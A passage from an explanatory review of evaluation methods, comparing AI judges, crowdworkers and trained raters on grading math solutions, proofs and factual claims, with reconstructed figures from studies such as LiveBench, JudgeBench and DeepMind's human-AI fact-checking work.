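A judge with this bias can still have a good overall score. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems and another solves 50%, and their successes are independent. The stronger model alone is right on 45% of problems, and the weaker model alone on 5%. A judge that always chooses the stronger model's solution would be right on 90% of the pairs with one correct solution, but wrong on every pair where only the weaker model was right.

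The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts using only word choice or patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The classifiers were right about 70–75% of the time. But these patterns may reveal which model wrote a solution, and the stronger model is usually right, so even a judge that checked every line carefully would be partly predictable from style.

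The difficulty of the problems may also explain the bias. If a strong model fails a problem that a weak one solves, the problem may be one that misleads strong models, including the judge. This may also be true of the GPT-4o failures that Findeis and colleagues used as math pairs. Researchers could test this by rewriting both solutions in the same style and judging them again. If the bias remained, shared mistakes would be a more likely cause than style.

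The bias is fairly harmless when judges compare whole models. All the large judges chose the better solver's answers more often, and the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of model pairs. The judges were much less useful for picking answers to single problems. On average, the answers chosen by the two best judges were correct only 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points more often than the better solver's answers. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking the majority among its answer and the two solvers' answers worked at least as well on average. Preference training uses verdicts on single problems, which these models were worse at giving.

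### Grading competition answers without the key

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, ran a smaller test to justify scoring their benchmark against known answers rather than with an AI judge. GPT-4 Turbo graded responses one at a time as correct or incorrect, without seeing the known answer. It graded its own responses and those of Claude 3 Opus to problems from high-school competitions, including the American AMC12 and the harder AIME, and the British SMC.

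The last column below converts the results to preference pairs. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. On the AMC12, for example, GPT-4 Turbo answered 27 of 50 problems correctly. As a judge, it accepted 32 of those answers and made 19 errors, so it must have accepted 20 of the 27 correct answers (74%) and 12 of the 23 wrong ones (52%). These rates convert to 61% on pairs.

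| Competition | Solver | Correct | Accepted by the judge | Judge's error rate | Score on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12 | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 64% | 38.0% | 61% |
| AMC12 | Claude 3 Opus | 56% | 43% | 38.8% | 63% |
| SMC | GPT-4 Turbo | 71% | 59% | 35.3% | 63% |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 53% | 29.4% | 71% |
| AIME | GPT-4 Turbo | 14% | 36% | 21.4% | 88% |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 7% | 17% | 10.3% | 94% |

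White and colleagues consider all these error rates far too high. The conversion supports this view on the AMC12 and SMC. Real pairs would probably be even harder, because T and F come from different problems here.

On the AIME, the two measures give different results. A judge that rejected every answer would have been wrong only 14% and 7% of the time, less often than GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo accepted all six correct answers and rejected 42 of the 51 wrong ones, so it could tell them apart to some degree. Six correct answers are too few to show how well, since a judge that accepts only 70% of correct solutions would still accept all six about 12% of the time.

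As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 52% of its own 23 wrong AMC12 answers but 29% of Claude's 21. The difference could come from self-preference, from GPT-4 Turbo repeating its own mistakes while checking, or from chance, since the samples are so small.

Some faulty solutions were probably labeled correct, because models taking the benchmark are told to guess if they can't find the answer, and AMC12 questions have only five answer choices. White and colleagues call the study preliminary and note that a more detailed prompt might improve the results.

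### From final answers to proofs

The 2024 error rates are a poor guide to current judges on problems with a final answer, because neither test used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) as the judge. Reasoning models were already far better at solving the problems, with OpenAI's o1-preview scoring 62.9% on LiveBench's math questions and GPT-4 Turbo 42.7%. A judge that can reliably solve a problem can compare its own answer with the two it is judging.

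Better solving doesn't guarantee better judging, though. Qwen 2.5 72B was the best solver in Stephan and colleagues' study, but the much smaller Qwen 2.5 14B was the better judge on all three sets of problems in the table. Researchers would need to repeat these tests with current models to find out how much models have improved. JudgeBench's math pairs are harder, so they can better distinguish between strong judges.

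Proofs are harder to judge because there is no final number to compare. The judge must decide whether each step follows from the last, and a single gap can invalidate the proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one AI judge assessing a whole solution agreed poorly with human labels. Five specialized judges did much better, with one checking the final answer and the other four looking for faults in the steps.

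Together, the five judges reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall *R*, the share of true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge with 93% precision and 93% recall scores 0.93. The test used only 80 examples from a development set, which researchers consult while designing a system, so the score could be lower on new proofs. Even so, dividing the task helped a great deal.

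Human labels for proofs often involve AI too. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked model-written proofs correct or incorrect and explained why. They could decline proofs beyond their expertise, and they flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them a summary of possible issues written by o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate.

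To check whether the summaries biased the judges, the researchers measured how often the judges' verdicts agreed with o4-mini's before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that there was no bias. But if people had become better at finding errors, and o4-mini was a reasonably good judge, agreement should have risen even without bias. The lack of a significant difference therefore also casts some doubt on the reported gain in accuracy, unless the later proofs were harder to judge.

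Experts don't agree on every proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90.4% agreement for competitions that mark proofs right or wrong, and notes that agreement will be lower on the olympiads' scale of 0 to 7. If two graders are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 90.4% agreement means that each is right about 95% of the time. A perfect AI judge would then score only about 95% against one grader's labels. Shared mistakes would lower both figures.

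None of these studies gives people and AI judges the same pairs of math solutions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* had students and small models judge answers to the same math questions, but showed them one response at a time. For proofs, the closest comparison is *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), in which graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants and a language model graded the same student work. It measures agreement on a rubric and doesn't have a known answer for every grade.

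The two groups of assistants, graduates and undergraduates, gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time. The model matched the graduates 67% of the time and the undergraduates 63%. The gap between the assistants' agreement with each other and their agreement with the model was widest on later parts of a problem that built on earlier ones. On one such part, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of the work and with the model on 33%.

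The reasons for the disagreements make the model look better than the percentages do. When two assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real error but treated it as more serious than the assistant did, or objected to a skipped step that the course allowed. Some of these disagreements might disappear if the graders only had to mark each proof right or wrong. The model's strictness might matter even less if it had to choose the better of two proofs, provided it was equally strict with both.

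*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, when judging proofs, the best inexpensive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match leading commercial models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. The top model changed between samples and benchmarks.

The researchers also found that accepting a proof only when every judge passed it gave higher precision than a majority vote, but missed more of the correct proofs. If three independent judges each accept 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, a majority vote accepts 97% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. A unanimous vote accepts less than 1% of the wrong proofs, but only 73% of the correct ones. On pairs of one correct and one wrong proof, the majority vote would score 93% and the unanimous vote 86%, so the stricter rule is better for certifying a proof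 than for choosing between two.

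## Checking facts: crowdworkers and a model that searches the web

Raters can check arithmetic from the page alone, but they need outside sources for most factual claims. On the LongFact pairs in the Apple and Cambridge study, the best AI judges had web search, while the people may have worked from memory. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compares crowdworkers with a fact-checking model on 1,918 sentences. Both could search the web. The study then tests ways of combining the two.

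The sentences come from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the whole answer but judged only one sentence of it. In a sample item, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater has to decide whether phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Any errors are Gemini's own, which avoids the problem that planted errors might not resemble real mistakes.

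### How the model checks a sentence

The fact-checking model is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that DeepMind trained on worked examples written by people. It follows the same steps as those people did:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for each claim, reading about five results per search, until it has enough to decide.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotes word for word.
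4. It explains whether the quotes support each claim.
5. It rates the sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

In one example, the model checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. It finds an adult requirement of 40 mg a day on one page and a figure of 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries on another, and it rates both claims accurate.

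The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The majority verdict of those runs became the model's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the model's *confidence*. For example, the confidence is 94% if 31 of 33 runs return "accurate" and 61% if only 20 do. It can't fall below 50% because there are only two possible verdicts.

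### People against the model

The human raters came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. DeepMind had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They completed a short tutorial and a quiz, and the researchers told them to put quality before quantity. DeepMind recruited for 800 hours of rating and collected about 10,200 ratings, an average of about 4.7 minutes each, including any searching and a share of the tutorial.

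Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the sentences. The majority vote, based on an average of 5.3 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6%, and the model was right on 87.7%. An appendix instead gives 84.7% for the majority vote in the same experiment, which would cut the model's lead over the majority vote from 7 points to 3.

The scoring was a little harder on people than on the model. Raters could say they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, and the researchers counted this as a mistake. The model always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate", so even its guesses had a chance of being right.

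These figures are also plain accuracies, which depend on the mix of accurate and inaccurate sentences. We can't convert them to scores on preference pairs without separate accuracies for each kind of sentence, so the 75.1% is not comparable with the scores on the LongFact pairs.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues then combined the two sets of ratings. They kept the model's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences (15%). On those 280, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time.

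The published percentages let us reconstruct roughly how many sentences each side got right:

| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) |
| 62% or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

The combined system takes the model's 1,513 correct verdicts from the first row and the people's 200 from the second. That makes 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

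The method depends on the fact that people's accuracy dropped by only 11 points on the doubtful sentences, while the model's dropped by 32. If the researchers had sent people 280 random sentences instead, overall accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%, because people are less accurate than the model on a typical sentence.

The gain of 1.6 points is about 31 sentences. At the raters' average speed, the 280 sentences took about 117 hours, or nearly four hours for each additional correct label. Having people rate everything took about 800 hours and gave a worse result.

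The researchers picked 62% because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high for new ones. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the model alone, so the improvement didn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. It matters more that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the model gave the same wrong answer in all its runs, the sentence would never be sent to a person.

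### Showing people the model's work

The model might still be useful on sentences where its verdict is poor, because it may have found the right web page and misread it. The researchers tested this with nine versions of an assistant, each showing a different part of the model's output, and a new group of unassisted raters for comparison. Each person took part in only one of the ten experiments. The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences in three of these experiments.

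| What raters saw from the model | All 280 | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the model's verdicts scored 15 points higher on the roughly 60% of sentences where the model was right, which added 9 points to the total. They scored about 16 points lower on the other 40%, where it was wrong, which took away 6.5. The net gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

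HCI researchers, who study how people use computers, call this *over-reliance*, meaning that people do worse with a wrong assistant than they would have done alone. The effect was statistically significant in three versions. Two showed the quotes, reasoning and verdicts, one with the confidence score and one without. The third showed only the overall verdict and the confidence score. Telling raters that the model was unsure therefore didn't stop them from following it, and neither did on-screen warnings that its output could be misleading. Some other versions lowered scores almost as much on sentences the model got wrong, so a version without a statistically significant effect isn't necessarily safe.

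Only the search results with selected quotes raised the total significantly (p = 0.023). Raters who saw these had to reach their own verdict. The quotes helped them when the model had judged correctly and didn't hurt when it had judged incorrectly. Search results without selected quotes made no clear difference, perhaps because raters had to search through them. Those raters took the longest.

The apparent benefit of the quotes may be due to chance. If none of the nine versions works and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.023 is about 19%. The researchers also repeated the comparison with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Accuracy was then 72.4% with the quotes and 68.9% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

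The bonus raised unassisted raters' overall accuracy only slightly, from 67.3% to 68.9%, although they improved more on the sentences that the model had got wrong. Raters who saw the model's verdicts still followed the wrong ones, even when offered the bonus.

One version showed raters two write-ups from the model, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This is a simple form of *debate*, in which a judge hears both sides from AI systems. Raters scored 64.9%, slightly below those who had no help. The debate neither misled them when the model's own verdict was wrong nor helped them when it was right. It contained twice as much text as the next longest version, so many raters may have ignored it, and DeepMind hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

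None of the versions saved time. Raters took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than without any.

### What practice changed

The researchers reran the version in which people saw the quotes, this time collecting more ratings per sentence so that they could take a majority vote. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%, or about 237. Adding the model's 1,513 correct verdicts gives 1,750 correct verdicts, or 91.2%. The paper reports 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding.

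This is two points above the 89.3% from unassisted people, but the assistance may not account for all of the difference. The researchers had opened the new experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many of these raters were more experienced than the first group. The raters also gave 6.4 ratings per sentence, up from 5.3, which usually makes a majority vote more accurate.

A third round separates the effect of practice from that of assistance more clearly, because experienced raters could join all of its experiments, including one without any help. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The table shows the total accuracy when the raters' majority votes replaced the model's verdicts on the doubtful sentences.

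| What the experienced raters saw | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The quotes now added 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The fullest version lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. So most of the apparent benefit of the quotes in the 91.3% result probably came from practice and extra votes. Routing still helped, since all four totals were higher than the model's 87.7%.

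The raters may have improved by learning, either here or in similar tasks for other teams. Better raters may also have been more likely to return. Either way, the model's lead in the first round was large partly because it was compared with beginners. The experienced raters' majority vote reached 85.8% on the full set, two points behind the model.

### Gold labels from trained raters

This study counts a sentence as accurate if most of three people from a separate group, trained by DeepMind to verify facts, said it was. The researchers reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. Even so, the model's 87.7% measures how often it matched these trained people, so it could never have scored higher than they did. The study shows that the model beat untrained crowdworkers who spent just under five minutes on a sentence, but it can't show that the model beats trained fact-checkers.

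If the labels contain random mistakes, the real gap is a little wider than the reported one. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 87.7% would correspond to a true accuracy of 91.9%, and the average rater's 75.1% to 77.9%, so the gap would grow from 12.6 to 14 points.

Mistakes that aren't random could move the result either way. The model learned from examples written by other trained raters, so it may share some conventions with the people who set the labels. Under the raters' instructions, for example, an opinion counts as accurate if it is reasonable and widely held. Crowdworkers had only a short tutorial to learn such rules, and some of their early "errors" may have been different readings of the task. This could also explain part of their improvement with practice.

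On the doubtful sentences, mistakes shared by the crowdworkers and the trained raters might instead favor the crowdworkers. Both groups may accept a false claim that appears on many websites. The crowdworkers led the model by about 30 of these sentences. Correcting a label that they had matched and the model hadn't would reduce the lead by two, so fifteen such labels out of 280 would be enough to erase it.

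Experts can be poor at labeling claims in one pass. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports written by AI systems. On a hidden set of claims with trusted answers, the specialists were right 60.8% of the time. Fact-checkers, including AI ones, could then challenge a label by submitting evidence, and an auditor decided whether to change it. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. These reports are harder to check than single Gemini sentences, so the 60.8% isn't an estimate for DeepMind's labels, but the improvement suggests that disputed labels are worth rechecking.

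*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) similarly used language models to flag examples in existing fact-checking benchmarks whose labels looked doubtful, which five of the paper's authors then reviewed. The fact-checking model was clearly at fault in 68 of the flagged cases. Another 159 were ambiguous, so a model that loses points on them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Careful labels are also expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that having three annotators verify a claim from scratch cost about $7.50. At that price, labeling 1,918 single claims would cost about $14,400. Two more annotators relabeled 50 of the claims, and all the labels for factual accuracy agreed for 94% of those 50. However, these two received the passage that the first group had relied on, so they could catch a misreading but were unlikely to find a better source that contradicted that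 passage.

### Assertive answers hide errors

The DeepMind raters were told to check a single sentence. People who rate whole answers have more to read and often less reason to doubt any particular line. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice.

Researchers had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked the kinds of error in each of the 1,500 responses. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the real error rates.

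The first two columns below show their figures, which exclude responses in which the model refused the request. The last two are calculated from those figures.

| Instruction on tone | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | Share of errors caught, at most | Score on pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 78% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 61% |
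| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 54% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Even if all their reports were correct, they caught at most 9% of those errors. If they had to choose between a correct and an incorrect assertive response on factual accuracy alone, and guessed at random when they saw no difference, they would be right at most 54% of the time.

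Some of the crowdworkers' error reports were probably wrong, which would make the true figures lower. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 error annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and judged only 45.3% of them fully correct. Language models did about as well. The study didn't vary tone, so it shows how reliable crowdworkers' error reports are in general, but not how assertiveness affects them.

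The researchers' own error rates in the table come from small samples, with 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. So assertive responses may not contain twice as many errors as cautious ones. But even if the true rates were equal, crowdworkers still reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones.

Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious tended to make responses shorter, with fewer factual claims, so raters may have given each claim more attention. When one model was told to be cautious, its response to a question about sloe gin contained a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and a description of ordinary gin. A cleaner test of tone would give raters the same facts and errors in two tones.

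Lack of time is probably part of the explanation. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. They therefore had under a minute and a half to read each response and look for seven kinds of error. The instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google, but that is too little time to look up every claim. Raters have to pick out the claims that seem doubtful, and a confident tone makes claims seem less doubtful.

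The researchers gave each response to about four people and took the majority verdict, which may also have hidden some errors. Suppose each person independently notices an error 30% of the time. At least three of the four will notice it in only 8% of cases, and exactly two in another 26%. If ties count as half, the group catches about 22% of the errors, fewer than the 30% one person would catch alone.

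### Factual errors count for little in overall ratings

Preference data usually records only which response a rater likes better, without a separate check for errors. Hosking and colleagues examined this using 900 responses, some written by models and some from existing reference texts. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

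The researchers then fitted a lasso regression to estimate how far the overall rating falls when each kind of error is present. Lasso shrinks all the estimates and sets the weakest to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstating information from the user's prompt lowered it much less.

Rarity can't explain this, because crowdworkers reported factual errors in about 6% of responses and refusals in only about 2%. Gaps in the error reports are a better explanation for part of it. If crowdworkers miss most factual errors, many responses that the regression treats as error-free contain one, which shrinks the estimated penalty. Refusals are easy to notice, so the estimate for them is less distorted. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about factual errors, since the raters may not have seen them. The effect on a model trained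 on the ratings is much the same whether raters miss the errors or don't care about them.

Crowdworkers' overall impression of a response also affected how many factual errors they reported. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced a response with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters who dislike an answer for other reasons seem more inclined to think it false, and raters who are impressed by an answer may be less inclined to check it.

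In the experiment on tone, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers note that this doesn't show which causes which, since better answers may also sound more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. The models differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat this only as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

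They suggest using trained raters with incentives for accuracy. The DeepMind results support using experienced raters more than paying for accuracy. Returning raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%, while the bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy on the doubtful ones.

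## Hard pairs with one correct response: where AI judges fail

DeepMind's raters could check most claims by finding the right web page. Logic puzzles and programming contest problems usually have no such page, so the judge has to work out which response is right. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from such problems in 2024 and added scores for newer models in 2025. The benchmark has 350 preference pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response.

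### Two responses from one model

The problems come from existing benchmarks with known answers. The 154 knowledge pairs use MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions that cover 14 disciplines and have up to ten answer options each. The 98 reasoning pairs and 56 math pairs come from LiveBench, and the 42 coding pairs come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept only questions that it had answered both rightly and wrongly. They then paired a correct response with a wrong one. For the knowledge pairs, GPT-4o wrote 7,000 responses to 1,400 questions, or five per question, and 347 questions produced both kinds. If the model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, five independent attempts include both kinds with probability

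1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

A question that GPT-4o gets right half the time has a 94% chance of passing the filter, compared with 23% for one that it gets right 95% of the time. The filter therefore favors questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Both responses in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model. Pairing responses from different models would have been simpler, but judges could then have relied on each model's style, as the judges that scored below chance on the APPS programs may have done. Correct and wrong responses are also almost the same length, averaging 562 and 561 tokens. One knowledge question asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right. GPT-4o's correct response lists the muscles involved and explains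 that the one on the left pulls the jaw across. A wrong response could have the same layout and tone but name the muscle on the right.

Style is only roughly constant, because a model may ramble more when it cannot solve a problem. A later paper, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), suggests that such stylistic signs of error are weak. It tested a judge that compares numerical representations of texts without reasoning. The judge scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, with an interval of 42.6% to 51.8%, so it found no usable difference between correct and wrong responses.

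As in LiveBench's own tests, some of the "correct" responses are probably lucky guesses. A question that GPT-4o gets right one time in ten has a 41% chance of passing the filter, and its correct response may be no better reasoned than the wrong one. The second model that checked the grading could catch formatting problems, but it would miss a mistake in the answer key because it received the same key.

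### Scores from 2024 and 2025

The table shows some of the original scores. In the first row, GPT-4o had to name the better response without explaining its choice. The judges in the other rows used the ArenaHard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.16% | 47.96% | 66.07% | 61.90% | 50.86% |
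| GPT-4o | 50.65% | 54.08% | 75.00% | 59.52% | 56.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.34% | 66.33% | 66.07% | 64.29% | 64.29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.09% | 82.65% | 80.36% | 92.86% | 73.14% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.99% | 69.39% | 83.93% | 83.33% | 70.57% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.53% | 89.80% | 87.50% | 100% | 80.86% |

The last three rows show reasoning models. Letting o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, think for longer raised its score by ten points, and it then judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. Longer thinking helped much less with the knowledge pairs, which made up 50 of the 67 pairs it still got wrong at high effort. A judge with more time can rework a puzzle until the steps fit, but it can't deduce facts it never learned, such as what each jaw muscle does.

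### What "random guessing" leaves out

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored about twice the 25% expected from coin flips, though Tan and colleagues describe it as just slightly better than random guessing. Their scoring rule has the judge compare each pair in both orders and counts the result as correct if both choices are correct, or if one is correct and the other is a tie.

The comparison also doesn't show how a judge fails. Skywork, a company that makes reward models, also trained two AI judges that never declared a tie, so their changed choices can be separated from their consistent errors. The larger judge was right in both orders on 57.43% of pairs, changed its choice on 18.29%, and was wrong in both orders on the remaining 24.28%. If each changed choice earns half a point, its score is 66.6%. For GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt, the paper doesn't report how many choices changed.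 Its score under the same rule could be anywhere from 56.6%, if it never changed its choice, to 78.3%, if it did so on every pair it didn't get right in both orders.

Some judges scored far below 50% without preferring wrong responses. JudgeLM-7B, an older judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, scored 25.14%, almost exactly what random guessing would score, and made inconsistent choices on 59.71% of pairs. PandaLM scored 13.14%, mostly because it called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. A judge that consistently chose the wrong response in most pairs could score just as low and would do far more damage to training.

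The scoring rule also affects a comparison with reward models. The order of the responses can't change a reward model's choice, so a reward model that guessed would score 50%. Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.29%, nine points more than Skywork's AI judge built on the same model. If the judge gets half a point whenever its choice changes with the order, it scores 62.9% and the gap disappears. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models do about as well as much more powerful language models, but part of that result comes from the scoring rule.

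### Solving and judging

Picking the right answer out of two seems like it should be easier than solving the problem. To test this, Tan and colleagues had four models solve the same problems whose answers the models had judged. The table gives the share of problems each model solved and the share of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Math: solved | Math: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
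|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.93% | 75.00% | 73.81% | 59.52% | 54.57% | 56.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.71% | 66.07% | 88.10% | 64.29% | 64.57% | 64.29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.86% | 69.64% | 66.67% | 50.00% | 57.71% | 56.86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.50% | 64.29% | 64.29% | 26.19% | 40.29% | 47.14% |

Llama's math figure here differs from the printed one because the paper seems to have swapped Llama's solving scores for math and reasoning. There are 56 math problems, and the printed 63.27% doesn't correspond to a whole number of them, while 67.86% corresponds to 38.

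Overall, the better solvers were also the better judges, and the two scores were close. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-4o sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, so its solving rate was likely to fall near the middle. The other three models are therefore better evidence of the link between solving and judging.

A judge would produce this pattern if it solved the problem itself and then looked for its own answer among the two responses. If it solves the problem correctly, it picks the correct response in both orders. If it makes the same mistake as the wrong response, it picks that response in both orders. If its answer matches neither, it has to guess, which rarely earns credit under the strict rule. Its score would therefore be slightly above the rate at which it solves the problems.

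Matching works less well for code. Two correct programs can have almost no lines in common, so a judge that has written its own correct program must still work out whether each of the other two does the same thing. This may be why GPT-4o solved 31 of the 42 coding problems but judged only 25 of the pairs correctly. It may also explain why prompting GPT-4o to write its own answer first raised its scores on knowledge, reasoning and math by 6 to 9 points over the plain prompt, while it judged one fewer coding pair correctly.

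With only 42 coding pairs, a difference of six is weak evidence by itself, but all four models scored lower at judging than at solving. For two of them, the gap can't be due to the strict scoring. With half a point for every coding pair it lost, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would reach 82.1%, still below the 88.1% of problems it solved, and Gemini would reach 63.1%, just below its 64.3%. GPT-4o and Llama could both end up above their solving rates.

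In math, GPT-4o judged 42 of 56 pairs correctly and solved 33 of the problems. Gemini also did better at judging than solving, by a larger margin, while Llama did better by only one pair. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in math are easier to identify. A judge can also try both final answers in the problem to see which one fits, but a solver isn't given any answers to try.

The coding weakness disappeared with reasoning models, which judged between 79% and 100% of the coding pairs correctly, perhaps because they could trace both programs on an example before answering. Solving ability doesn't fully explain judging ability, since the best solver in the math study by Stephan and colleagues was not the best judge.

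### Judging pairs made from one's own responses

The researchers also made 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs and 56.6% on its own.

Claude's pairs were harder for judges in general, and each set was especially hard for the model that wrote it. Suppose that any judge scores *d* points lower on Claude's pairs, and that a model scores another *s* points lower when judging its own pairs. Claude's score fell by 19.5 points from GPT-4o's pairs to its own, so d + s = 19.5. GPT-4o's score fell by 2.7 points from its own pairs to Claude's, so d − s = 2.7. Solving these gives about 11 points for the harder pairs and 8 for judging its own. With samples this small, either figure could be off by five or six points.

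Later scores support the first part. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), four judges that had written neither set of pairs scored 5 to 9 points lower on Claude's pairs than on GPT-4o's.

The drop comes from the filter, which selects questions on which the model that wrote the responses is unsure. If Claude is unsure whether a wrong answer is correct when it writes, it will probably still be unsure when it judges. Self-preference plays no part, because both responses in a pair come from the same model and a judge that favors its own style would favor them equally.

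To measure self-preference, researchers need pairs in which only one response is the judge's own, and a way to separate favoring its own responses from shared mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues did this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's, which removed little of the apparent bias. Tan and colleagues give self-preference as a reason to use a single author but didn't measure it.

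Evidence from the newest models is thin and comes from tasks without a single correct answer. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and one of three judges. It scored Claude Opus 5, another contestant, 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. That could be self-preference, but a judge that is strict with everyone would do the same. The gap would be stronger evidence of self-preference if GPT-5.6 Sol marked down its rivals but not itself.

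*Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports no leniency towards models from the judge's own company, on the grounds that each judge agreed least with the human experts on those models. But low agreement can come from too much leniency as well as too much strictness. Better evidence is that the judges' mistakes were more often too strict than too lenient overall, with the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly rejecting more than three items for every one they wrongly accepted. A false positive rate for each judge on its own company's models would test for leniency more directly.

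Using a judge from another company to guard against self-preference doesn't remove the mistakes that judges share. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, compared with 0.40 among Gemini judges.

### Scores of 2026 judges

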